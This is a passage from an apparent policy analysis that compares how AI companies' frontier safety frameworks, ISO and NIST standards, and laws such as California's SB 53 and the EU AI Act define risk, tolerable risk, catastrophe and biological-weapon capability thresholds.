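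The consensus procedure only partly explains the loose wording. ISO committees have also used consensus to set exact dimensions for screw threads and shipping containers. Consensus tends to produce loose wording when members disagree about values or can't measure the thing in question, and both are true of acceptable AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 also has to suit organisations of every kind, which would be an argument against a single limit even if members could easily agree on one.

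Authors may also choose vagueness because it is useful. Eisenberg, a scholar of organisational communication, argued in 1984 that clarity is a poor measure of successful communication because people in organisations have several goals, which often conflict. He described three benefits of "strategic ambiguity". It promotes "unified diversity", in which people support the same statement but interpret it differently. It makes change easier, because an organisation can reinterpret a loose commitment without announcing a reversal. It also strengthens whatever readers already believe about the author, which protects people in privileged positions.

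A company that writes a frontier safety policy can get all three benefits. Sixteen companies could sign the Seoul commitments while holding different views of what would be intolerable. A company that promised to keep risk at "acceptable levels" can later change which level it accepts without changing the sentence. The phrase itself is unlikely to change anyone's opinion, because readers will see it as a sign of caution or as a loophole depending on whether they already trust the company.

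Eisenberg did not mean this as an accusation, and ambiguity can help people with different interests act together. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast this view with a more pessimistic one, in which ambiguity is a continuing problem because the parties never state their aims and so struggle to agree. Both views can be true of the same text at different times. Loose wording may have helped to get sixteen signatures in May 2024, but it will cause problems if two signatories ever need to decide together whether one of them has broken its commitments.

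Conversely, people can agree on decisions without agreeing on principles. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that participants in legal disputes often accept the same result, and a fairly narrow reason for it, while disagreeing about fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two AI companies would do this if both withheld a model that could design pathogens, one because it expected too many deaths and the other because it thought any such help was wrong. They would agree in substance on that case, perhaps without sharing any technical terms.

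The frameworks have mostly gone the other way, sharing abstractions and leaving the particulars open. Sunstein (2007) also discusses this pattern in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*. People who disagree deeply can still write a constitution together if they agree on formulas such as "freedom of speech" and leave the applications for later. On a generous reading, the Seoul commitments did the same for AI. The analogy is weakest on who decides the later cases. Courts interpret constitutions, and their rulings bind people who read the words differently. When a company interprets its own threshold, other companies don't have to accept the interpretation and may never hear about it.

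Sociologists of science have a kinder account of words that different groups read differently. Star and Griesemer, in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), studied the early decades of Berkeley's Museum of Vertebrate Zoology, where professional scientists depended on amateurs and administrators with their own aims. They concluded that the groups cooperated by standardising their methods and sharing what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects. A boundary object is adaptable enough to suit each group's viewpoint and robust enough to remain recognisably the same thing to all of them. Standardised forms are one of the four types they describe. An amateur and a zoologist could both use a form recording where and when someone collected an animal, whatever each thought the collection was for.

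"Capability threshold" might be a boundary object for AI developers, regulators and outside evaluators. But Star complained in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that people who borrowed the idea concentrated on flexible interpretation and neglected its other parts, including the movement between a loose common version of the object and more tailored local ones. Her complaint suggests that the shared AI term can be loose only if each company has an exact version for its own use and can work back and forth between the two. If no company has an exact version, the term is just vague. The museum also had standard methods for recording specimens, while AI developers have no equally settled way to record that a model has crossed a threshold.

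### Policies that drift from practice

Meyer and Rowan argued that an organisation gains support by describing itself in terms that society already considers rational and proper, because outsiders then assume that it is pursuing proper ends. An organisation that lacks the expected offices and procedures looks negligent, even if it does good work. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which helps to protect an organisation from charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it. Another is the economic forecast that nobody reads or believes. It still reassures investors, and managers can use it to show that they were prudent if a plan later fails.

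In many organisations, the procedures that look proper may then get in the way of the work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations often solve this problem by decoupling, which means letting a lasting gap open between formal policy and daily activity. They keep the policy, make their goals vaguer and avoid close inspection. An industry of such organisations would have similar formal structures and very different practices. This is the least comforting explanation for the shared vocabulary of AI risk, because it implies that we can learn almost nothing about what the companies do from the resemblance between their policies.

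Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence people place in such policies is "in no way fraudulent", and that staff often commit themselves to making things work informally. They did not expect decoupling everywhere, and placed organisations on a scale. At one end, producers whose output customers can easily evaluate have to keep policy and practice close together. At the other end are organisations such as schools, whose results are hard to judge. Different parts of an AI company's business belong at different points on this scale. Customers notice quickly if a model writes bad code, but nobody can tell from a year without a catastrophe whether a company had excellent safeguards or was lucky.

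Inspection would make drift harder. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by independent assessors. SB 53 became law without that requirement. It does require developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk before deploying a new model and to describe the role of any outside evaluators, but they may redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Both provisions give outsiders some chance of learning about a gap, though usually after it has had consequences.

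*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) provides direct evidence of decoupling in a neighbouring field. It draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. Many had established procedures such as release reviews, documentation and reusable tools, but Ahlawat and colleagues found "significant decoupling" between these practices and changes in the direction of products. The ethics staff had little authority over products, depended on support from senior managers, and struggled to make a case about speculative harms. They had most success when they presented concerns as matters of regulation or product quality.

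These interviews are only moderately good evidence about frontier safety policies. Ethics staff who feel ignored may underrate their own influence, and a published policy that names the conditions for withholding a model may give safety staff more authority than a statement of ethical principles gave the ethics staff interviewed. The findings are also a reason to welcome official vocabulary. If product teams respond to arguments about compliance, a safety researcher is more likely to persuade them by citing NIST, ISO or SB 53 than by only expressing a worry. Employees might therefore hold a company to these words even if it adopted them for appearances.

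### Telling the explanations apart

Immature science and strategic ambiguity are the hardest two explanations to tell apart because their predictions match in most cases. Both predict vague wording where a commitment could block a company's release and nobody can measure the danger, and both allow exact wording where a commitment is easy to meet and measure. Their predictions differ when a commitment is burdensome but measurable. Suppose evaluators develop a reliable test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A company that had kept its definition loose for want of such a test would be expected to write the test and a score into its next policy, while one that wanted flexibility would be expected to praise the test but keep the old wording.

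One small early clue is that the companies at Seoul accepted a looser requirement for thresholds than British officials had recommended in 2023. Measurement had surely not got worse in the meantime, so immature science doesn't explain the change by itself. Companies may have resisted a rule that would bind them, officials may have needed wording that all sixteen would sign, or officials may have decided that their first recommendation was unrealistic. Only the negotiating drafts, or the people who wrote them, could settle which explanation is right.

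The other explanations make predictions too, and some are easier to check than others:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Can an outsider check it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Immature science | Definitions tighten wherever tests improve, even when that is costly | Partly, by comparing published versions |
| Strategic ambiguity | Definitions stay loose where exact ones could block a release | Partly, by the same comparison |
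| Legal pressure | References to standards rise after a law rewards them and fall after its repeal | Yes |
| Imitation | Later policies repeat arbitrary details from prominent earlier ones | Yes, though a shared source can look the same |
| Professional training | Terms follow people from one employer to the next | Only where documents name their authors |
| Boundary objects | Each organisation has its own exact working definition | Rarely, because most working definitions are internal |
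| Decoupling | Companies with similar policies treat similar models differently | Rarely, without internal records or an inspection |

SB 53 makes the prediction about legal pressure unusually easy to test, because its clause on standards applies to large frontier developers but not to smaller ones. If the law makes companies cite NIST and ISO, citations should have risen more among companies above the $500 million line than among those below it. Comparing the change in each group is better than comparing totals, since large companies probably cited standards more often to begin with. Colorado's repeal is a weaker test, because a company that no longer has a reason to cite NIST there might still have one in California.

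Comparing immature science and strategic ambiguity as explanations can begin now, but it will take longer. The low grades in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* fit both, so someone would have to grade later versions of the frameworks in the same way, threshold by threshold. For each threshold, they would also record whether a good test existed when the company wrote it and what the company would have lost by crossing it. The published versions are enough for the grading. Judging when a test became good enough is harder, and independent evaluators would be the best people to ask.

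## What the frameworks mean by risk, tolerance and catastrophe

Judging whether a company has tightened its definitions requires knowing what they are now. The frameworks differ on what "risk" means. Some define it by what could happen to an organisation's objectives, and others by what could happen to people. They differ more on how much risk is tolerable, and most on what counts as a "catastrophe". In one engineering standard a catastrophe starts at two deaths, while in one company's policy it means something close to the destabilisation of the world.

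### Risk to whom?

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, defines it as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) quotes both definitions while comparing company policies with international standards. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act follows the medical standard's definition almost word for word.

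A hypothetical case shows the difference. A company releases a model's weights publicly, so anyone can run the model without the company's knowledge. The company's only written objectives are to gain users and raise its share price. Its staff think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that someone will use the model to poison a town's water and kill 100 people. They also think that investigators would never trace the attack to the model and that no law would make the company pay.

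The attack is a risk under the medical definition, and multiplying probability by severity, the simplest way to combine them, gives 0.001 × 100, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. Under ISO 31000's definition, the company could leave the attack out of its risk register because it would not affect the number of users or the share price. If the company then adds the objective that its models should not help to kill anyone, the attack becomes a risk under ISO 31000 too, even though the model has not changed.

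ISO 31000 is broader than its one-sentence definition of risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it asks organisations to consider possible impacts on individuals, communities and vulnerable groups, and risk management standards expect them to weigh consequences for people outside the organisation. A conscientious user would probably list the poisoning as a risk. But a company that copied only the definition into its own policy could quote ISO accurately and still ignore the poisoning.

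NIST drew on both traditions. It defines risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which, following ISO 31000, can be good or bad. It counts harm to individuals, communities, society, the environment or the planet, so the poisoned water is a risk under NIST's definition whatever the company's objectives are.

Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies tend to leave the definition of risk implicit, but OpenAI's refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds over a baseline, and Microsoft's seems to rely on the same idea. If nine in ten of the poisonings would have succeeded without the model, the marginal risk is 0.01 expected deaths a year, a tenth of the original figure. Marginal risk is a sensible measure if the question is whether releasing the model makes the world more dangerous. But two companies that report different levels of "risk"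 may be measuring the same danger in two ways.

Some companies also screen out certain risks before they measure anything. In the 2025 policies that Ziosi and colleagues read, OpenAI considered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's criteria were similar, but they used "catastrophic" instead of "severe" and did not require the risk to be measurable. OpenAI included that requirement because a company can't tell when a model has crossed a threshold that nobody can measure. But the requirement could exclude a serious danger because the tests for it are poor.

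### How much is too much?

NIST leaves this question to the user and defines tolerance by reference to the organisation's own objectives. Its definition of risk omits those objectives, but they still affect which risks an organisation accepts. The company with the free model would have to record the poisoning as a risk, but it could then accept that risk in order to gain users. NIST does tell organisations to follow any limits that their law, sector or profession already sets. That helps more in medicine or banking than at a company training frontier models, where few such limits exist.

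NIST has a good reason not to prescribe a risk tolerance. The same framework has to serve a bank that screens loan applications and a laboratory whose model might help to design a pathogen, and no single number would suit both. NIST acknowledges that where people have not worked out how to specify a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable". Frontier AI looks like a clear example.

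Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is an example of a prescribed tolerance. Ziosi and colleagues note that for a single aircraft flying continuously, this would mean one failure in about 114,155 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously and just meeting the limit would have one roughly every eleven years. The rule specifies the event, the unit of exposure and the maximum frequency, and a manufacturer with a tight budget can't choose a looser limit. NIST specifies none of the three, and it accepts that organisations may have different tolerances because their priorities and resources differ.

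Regulators can also set a limit relative to other dangers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans face, according to Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) in *Affirmative safety*. They want something similar for advanced AI, where regulators would set limits and developers would have to prove that they meet them. As examples, they suggest 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation. They don't give a period for these figures, and nobody could use the figures without one. For a company that releases ten models a year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model would allow ten times as much risk as the same limit per year.

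The Berkeley group's advice on intolerable risk falls between NIST's position and this one. Barrett and colleagues want tolerance thresholds to reflect broadly recognised ideas of what is unacceptable, so a company can't justify its tolerance by its own objectives alone. That rules out some excuses in the water example, because nearly everyone considers mass poisoning unacceptable. It helps much less with the probability. People who agree that the outcome would be terrible may still disagree about whether one chance in a thousand is low enough, and there may be no broadly recognised view to consult. Wasil and colleagues propose that a regulator set the acceptable probability.

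The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, a legal term defined in the AI Act. Measure 4.1, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), requires companies that sign the Code to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for each systemic risk they identify and to explain how the thresholds guide their decisions. This is stricter than NIST's approach, since a company's statement that it judged a risk acceptable would not be a measurable threshold, but two signatories could still set different thresholds.

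In its document for complying with these laws, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless further safeguards bring the risk down. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do, considers the scale and probability of harm, and adds safety margins. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly through a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A careful company may need such judgment when tests are unreliable, but outsiders cannot infer from it what probability of disaster OpenAI would accept.

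Anthropic has moved to another kind of tolerance. By its own account, its earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Under its policy since February 2026, it instead publishes reports on whether its models' benefits to the world justify the risks of training or deploying them. These rules differ even if "risk" means the same thing in both. Under a fixed limit, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster is either acceptable or not, whether it writes advertisements or finds cancer drugs. When a company weighs risks against benefits, the cancer drugs can justify a risk that the advertisements could not. The company also has to estimate the benefits, and it has a commercial reason to estimate them generously.

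### Evaluating a risk and evaluating a model

"Evaluation" also causes confusion, because risk managers and AI developers use it for different stages of the work. The table lists the four steps of risk management in ISO's terms, each with the nearest equivalent that Ziosi and colleagues found in company policies.

| ISO's term | What it means in ISO's vocabulary | Nearest equivalent in company policies |
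|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding, recognising and describing risks | Usually a list of risks fixed in advance |
| Risk analysis | Understanding a risk and determining its level | Mostly model evaluations, meaning tests of what the model can do |
| Risk evaluation | Comparing that level with set criteria to decide whether it is acceptable | Comparing the model's abilities with a capability threshold |
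| Risk treatment | Changing the risk | Safeguards, also called mitigations |

When a company announces that it has "evaluated" a new model for biological risk, an engineer there may mean, for example, that the model answered 62 percent of the questions on a laboratory troubleshooting test. A risk manager trained on ISO standards could reasonably take the announcement to mean that the company had compared the level of risk with a limit and reached a decision. To get from the score to the decision, somebody has to estimate how much more likely an attack becomes when attackers can use a model with that score, and how many people the attack would harm.

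Ziosi and colleagues found that estimate missing more often than anything else. They compared the 2025 policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's general risk standard, its AI adaptation (ISO/IEC 23894), its medical device standard and a guide on writing safety standards. They left out ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers how an organisation runs its processes in general. The companies' thresholds mostly described abilities or frightening scenarios, and were only implicitly connected to severity and likelihood. Under ISO/IEC 23894, however, an organisation should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to determine the level of risk, and how to handle several risks in combination.

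The companies also seldom explained why they set their thresholds where they did. Ziosi and colleagues considered Anthropic one of the most explicit, because it cited US biosafety levels as the basis for its own. But that precedent is a reason for having a series of levels, and gives little reason for placing a given model at one level rather than the next. It was also unclear whether levels with the same name were equally dangerous. OpenAI used "high" and "critical" for several kinds of risk, and a reader could not tell whether a high cyber risk was supposed to be about as bad as a high biological one.

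The companies' frameworks also differ from ISO in using fixed lists of risks, while the EU's Code is closer to ISO. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that Measure 2.1 of the Code has signatories follow a structured process to compile a list of systemic risks, looking at a model's capabilities and other sources of risk. A company with only a preset list will test for the dangers it thought of when it wrote the policy. Meta was a partial exception among the five companies because it mentioned workshops with outside experts as a way of finding new risks.

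In some respects the companies were ahead of the standards. Anthropic and Microsoft ran quick checks for early signs of dangerous abilities and did fuller tests if they found any, a practice that Ziosi and colleagues said was rare in general risk standards. Some companies had procedures for reporting serious incidents, and some provided for outside groups to stress-test their safeguards. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is a long time given how quickly frontier AI changes.

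Ziosi and colleagues would combine the rigour of the standards with the companies' more specific methods. That seems right but incomplete, because a company could easily reorganise its policy under ISO's four headings and still have no way to turn a test score into a level of risk. The comparison is also a year old, and Anthropic has since promised regular reports that assess overall risk by considering its models' capabilities, the ways people might misuse them and the safeguards in place. These reports would supply the missing estimate, though its quality has to be judged from the reports themselves. Anthropic plans to have outside reviewers comment on them publicly.

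### What counts as a catastrophe

NIST comes closest to a fixed limit when it says that development and deployment should stop if "catastrophic risks are present", but it gives no number of deaths or dollars. Other authors have given numbers, or at least examples, and these differ widely.

The lowest threshold for catastrophe comes from the international standard for electronic safety systems that Wasil and colleagues cite. It classifies a consequence as "catastrophic" if it involves multiple deaths and "critical" if it involves one. It also uses "marginal" for major injuries, a different sense from "marginal risk" in OpenAI's policy.

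California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold. As summarized by Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing what would be a crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human intervention, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

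A model whose bad medical advice killed 200 people, one at a time, would not meet those conditions, because there would be no single incident and no listed conduct. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes information that a person could get in much the same form from another public source, which gives the law a baseline much like the one in the companies' concept of marginal risk. It excludes harm from a model used with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

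New York's RAISE Act used the term "critical harm". The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Gluck notes that it also had a stricter test of causation for harm done by another person. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the person's conduct had to be a foreseeable and probable result of those activities, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm. The state later amended the act and lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

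The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a casualty figure, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the risk must be able to spread at scale. This definition covers cases that SB 53 omits, such as a model that manipulates large numbers of voters without injuring anyone. It is also harder to apply, because counting injuries is easier than agreeing on what is a significant effect on society.

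The Act has a separate term, "serious incident", for events that developers must report. According to CSIS, these include death or serious harm to one person, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Readers can easily mistake this list for the definition of systemic risk and conclude that the European threshold is a single death.

Anthropic uses none of these definitions in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026. In a footnote, it explains that "catastrophic risk" refers in general to the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term "in its plain meaning" and addresses legal definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate documents. Its footnote on one class of weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19, which gives a rough idea of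 the scale.

Suppose that an AI agent, with no meaningful human direction, breaks into a hospital network and disables its equipment. Twelve people die, another 60 are seriously injured, and property damage totals $300 million. The laws define the risk of an incident, not the incident itself, so the question is whether they would cover a foreseeable risk of this event.

| Definition | Covered? | Reason |
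|---|---|---|
| The engineering scale that Wasil and colleagues cite | Yes | More than one death |
| SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | Yes | 72 people killed or seriously injured, and the line is 50 |
| RAISE's "critical harm", as first passed | No | 72 is below 100 |
| The figures in OpenAI's compliance document | No | OpenAI counts fatalities, and there are only 12 |
| The AI Act's "systemic risk" | Unclear | Depends on how far the effects could spread |
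| Anthropic's "catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly not | No threat to human survival or to global systems |

OpenAI's row is the surprising one, because OpenAI wrote that document partly to comply with SB 53, yet its definition doesn't mention serious injuries, which the law counts. The definition covers the risk that a model will play a material part in more than 50 deaths, or in property damage or losses of $1 billion, and these figures match the law's. OpenAI puts the word "including" before the figures, so it could still treat the hospital attack as severe harm, and California's definition applies to OpenAI in any case. Still, the mismatch shows that a definition can change even when a company is trying to restate it.

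### Why two companies keep two sets of documents

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It could have presented its existing policy on catastrophic risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as the framework the law requires. Anthropic explained that the new document would serve SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the older policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law "or otherwise differs" from it. In the policy, Anthropic adds that it wants to stay focused on its highest-priority risks and not expand the text to address every legal duty.

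OpenAI (2026) gave a similar explanation on May 28, when it published its equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework. The document covers both California and the EU, so OpenAI uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under the California law and systemic risks under the EU one. The word therefore has a third meaning in OpenAI's document, wider than either law's.

The companies' explanation is reasonable, because a developer may want to revise its own safety policy much more often than legislators amend a law. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Gluck reports that a large developer has 30 days to publish any material change to its SB 53 framework, along with a justification. With a separate compliance document, the developer can revise its voluntary policy without triggering that duty each time.

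Another likely advantage, which neither company mentions, is that a company can keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. A large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published framework, so it has reason to include only promises it is sure to keep. Putting the ambitious ones elsewhere could be good for safety if they would otherwise disappear. But readers should be careful about which document they quote, because the definitions of catastrophic risk differ. If Anthropic says in a voluntary report that catastrophic risk is low, that does not mean it considers an attack killing 60 people unlikely.

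In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, but it declined to adopt that definition in its own policy, which took effect the following month. The two positions are compatible, since a regulator needs a definition it can apply to a reluctant company, and a company may prefer to focus its own effort on the worst outcomes. But Anthropic now uses the phrase with a plain meaning in its policy and a legal meaning in its compliance framework.

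### Agreement on procedure, disagreement on scope

CSIS has the widest comparison of these rules, with analysis through June 2026. It covers six state bills (from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts), the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and an Anthropic proposal for transparency rules. Of these nine frameworks, some are now law, some are voluntary, and some failed, including California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

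CSIS found that all nine share four elements: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it in some form, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Nearly all also have security requirements, and most protect whistleblowers. CSIS calls this agreement on how to govern, and contrasts it with disagreement on what to govern: which companies have duties, which models are covered, which risks matter and how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

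SB 53 covers far fewer models than the EU's rules do. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above SB 53's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations and about fifteen more were between that and the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. SB 53's definition of catastrophe therefore made no difference for most of these models, because the law did not cover them. The EU can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, whereas SB 53 no longer includes a clause that would have let California's attorney general propose something similar.

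The nine frameworks do agree, but they were not developed independently. Six are state bills, and CSIS reports that lawmakers in different states coordinated. The same companies and many of the same experts and advocacy groups took part in developing several of the frameworks. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code. CSIS describes this as coevolution and doubts that Europe simply exported its rules. The four shared elements are also very general. Two developers could each publish a framework, assess a model and add one weak filter, and then one could release its model while the other withheld its own.

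CSIS cautiously describes the common elements as the minimum that the parties would accept, and presents them as a possible basis for a federal law. Judging by its comparison, Congress could copy the procedures fairly easily but would then have to choose among the definitions.

### Whether the law settles the meaning

Legal definitions of catastrophe seem to be starting to converge, at least in the United States. SB 53's threshold of 50 people now also appears in the final RAISE Act, Illinois's law and the Massachusetts bill. Of the current bills that CSIS studied, only Michigan's uses a different number, 100. OpenAI's compliance document also uses 50, but only for deaths. Courts can also settle disputed wording for every company that a law covers. If a court ever has to decide what "materially contribute" means in SB 53, its ruling will probably affect how every large developer's lawyers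 read the phrase.

The laws have so far added to the meanings of "catastrophe" that companies use. Anthropic and OpenAI had their own ideas of catastrophe before SB 53, and their 2023 policies both mentioned economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the figure in the law. They kept those ideas and wrote new documents for the legal definition, and both warn readers that the voluntary policy may use the term differently. This is at least honest, and it is better than using the same word with different meanings in one document.

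Even if every developer adopted the same definition of catastrophic risk, the harder question of how likely a catastrophe may be would remain open. SB 53 specifies how much harm makes a risk catastrophic, but on likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The aviation rule specifies both the kind of failure and how often it may happen. Two developers could apply SB 53's definition, agree that a model had a 1 in 500 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and still disagree about whether to release it, because one accepts a chance of up to 1 in 100 and the other accepts no more than 1 in 100,000.

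## How company danger thresholds differ

Frontier safety policies mostly set their limits by describing what a model must be able to do, and for whom, to count as dangerous. The descriptions overlap a good deal, but a model can clearly cross one company's threshold while another company's wording makes it unclear whether the model has crossed theirs.

The policies also differ in age. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) still quoted it in mid-November. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on April 17. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025. In August, OpenAI promised to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), but two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used its thresholds to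 classify a new model.

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published their policies in February 2025. Meta issued a new one in 2026, so the 2025 version doesn't show what Meta requires now. The 2025 version is still worth comparing because its baseline is unusual. A baseline is the situation against which a company measures the harm a model adds.

### One model, six policies

Suppose a model meaningfully helps a person with basic technical training towards a known biological weapon. This is close to the central case that all six companies had in mind, so it should be easy to classify. The table shows which label each policy would give the model.

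| Company and date of wording | Label | Does the model get it? | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" | Probably | Whether the help is "significant" and the weapon could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" | Yes, if the help enables the person to create the weapon | How much help is "meaningful" |
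| Google, April 2026 | "CBRN uplift level 1", or the tracked level below it | Not settled | How much harm to expect, and whether the person's resources are low or medium |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "Critical" | Possibly | Whether someone with basic training is low-skilled |
| Meta, February 2025 | "Critical" or "High" | Not settled | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack or only help with one |
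| Amazon, February 2025 | "Critical Capability Threshold" | Only if the person could reliably make and use the weapon | How reliable is reliable enough |

("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

The labels don't reliably show how worried each company would be. OpenAI has two levels, and the model in this example belongs on the lower one, below "Critical". Google uses "Critical Capability Level" as its ordinary name for a threshold. A headline that a model had "reached critical" would therefore be much more alarming about an OpenAI model than about a Google one.

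OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and reserves "Critical" for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. It puts this model at "High" because giving more people access to a known weapon amplifies an existing route, however many people the weapon might kill.

The word "towards" in the example also matters, because most of the policies are about completing the task. OpenAI's wording requires that the model enable a novice to create a known threat. Anthropic's covers significant help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, and Amazon's covers making and using one. Suppose the model could guide someone through making a weapon but could not help them use it. OpenAI would have to call the model "High". Amazon's threshold would not apply on a literal reading. Anthropic's is ambiguous, because help with the hardest part of a task can be significant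 help with the whole task.

### Who gets the help, and with what weapon

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the user in similar terms. Anthropic refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate STEM degrees. OpenAI refers to novices, which it defines as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". An electrical engineer fits Anthropic's example but may not fit OpenAI's definition, since it is unclear whether electrical engineering is relevant to biology. The difference is small, and an evaluator could remove it by recruiting only biology graduates for a test.

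Google's wording is harder to compare with these two because it describes the user's resources, not their skill. Its threshold concerns "low to medium resourced actors", and the framework doesn't specify how much money, equipment or staff that means. A biology graduate working alone would surely qualify, but so might a small group of experienced scientists with little money, who are not novices by OpenAI's definition.

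OpenAI's biology thresholds leave a gap for some models that help experts but not novices. Suppose a model saves an expert months of work on a known weapon but can't get a novice through the process. The "High" threshold covers help for novices. The "Critical" threshold covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can, when connected to suitable equipment, complete the whole process for a regulated or new threat without human intervention. The model meets neither threshold. Anthropic's two thresholds leave roughly the same gap, whereas Google's might cover the model if the expert had few resources.

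There is a reasonable argument for leaving the gap. An expert who could already make the weapon gains only speed, while a novice gains a new ability, and there are far more novices. The argument is weaker if many experts are willing to attack but are held back by the time it takes. The gap may also not last long at any given company, because a model that greatly helps experts will probably be followed by one that helps novices.

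The order of the companies can change when the weapon is new. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, in version 3.3, to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The threshold now concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. A model crosses it if the team could use the model, from design through deployment, in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that there are hundreds of such specialists.

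A model could cross OpenAI's threshold for new weapons without crossing Anthropic's. For example, it might supply what a leading specialist still needs to make a new weapon but be of little use to a team without a specialist. OpenAI would class the model as "Critical" if the threat was dangerous enough, because it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, but the model would fall short of Anthropic's threshold because it did not substitute for the scarce expertise. Comparing the two policies fairly would require testing the model with both kinds of user.

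Google has no separate level for new weapons. A new weapon matters under Google's wording only if it raises the expected harm, which it often would, because defenders are less likely to have prepared for it.

### Ability or expected harm

OpenAI's biological threshold describes something a person could do with the model's help, while Google's is met when the model gives people enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on the attackers as well as the model, so two companies could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached Google's threshold.

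Suppose a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon that would probably kill about thirty people. OpenAI's threshold, read alone, covers this case, because it mentions known biological or chemical threats without setting a minimum number of deaths. But OpenAI built the whole framework around "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An evaluator could therefore argue that thirty deaths are outside the framework's scope. The text does not make clear which reading is right.

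Google added a level for roughly this case in April 2026. Its "Tracked Capability Level" for CBRN weapons covers a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm". The addition is sensible because the policy previously had no formal level for serious dangers below its main threshold. But Google does not put a number on either "significant" or "severe", so readers can't tell where between thirty and thirty thousand deaths it would draw the line.

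Anthropic's wording falls between the other two. Its threshold is the ability to make weapons, but only weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". That probably excludes a weapon that would kill thirty people, because Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms AI could cause.

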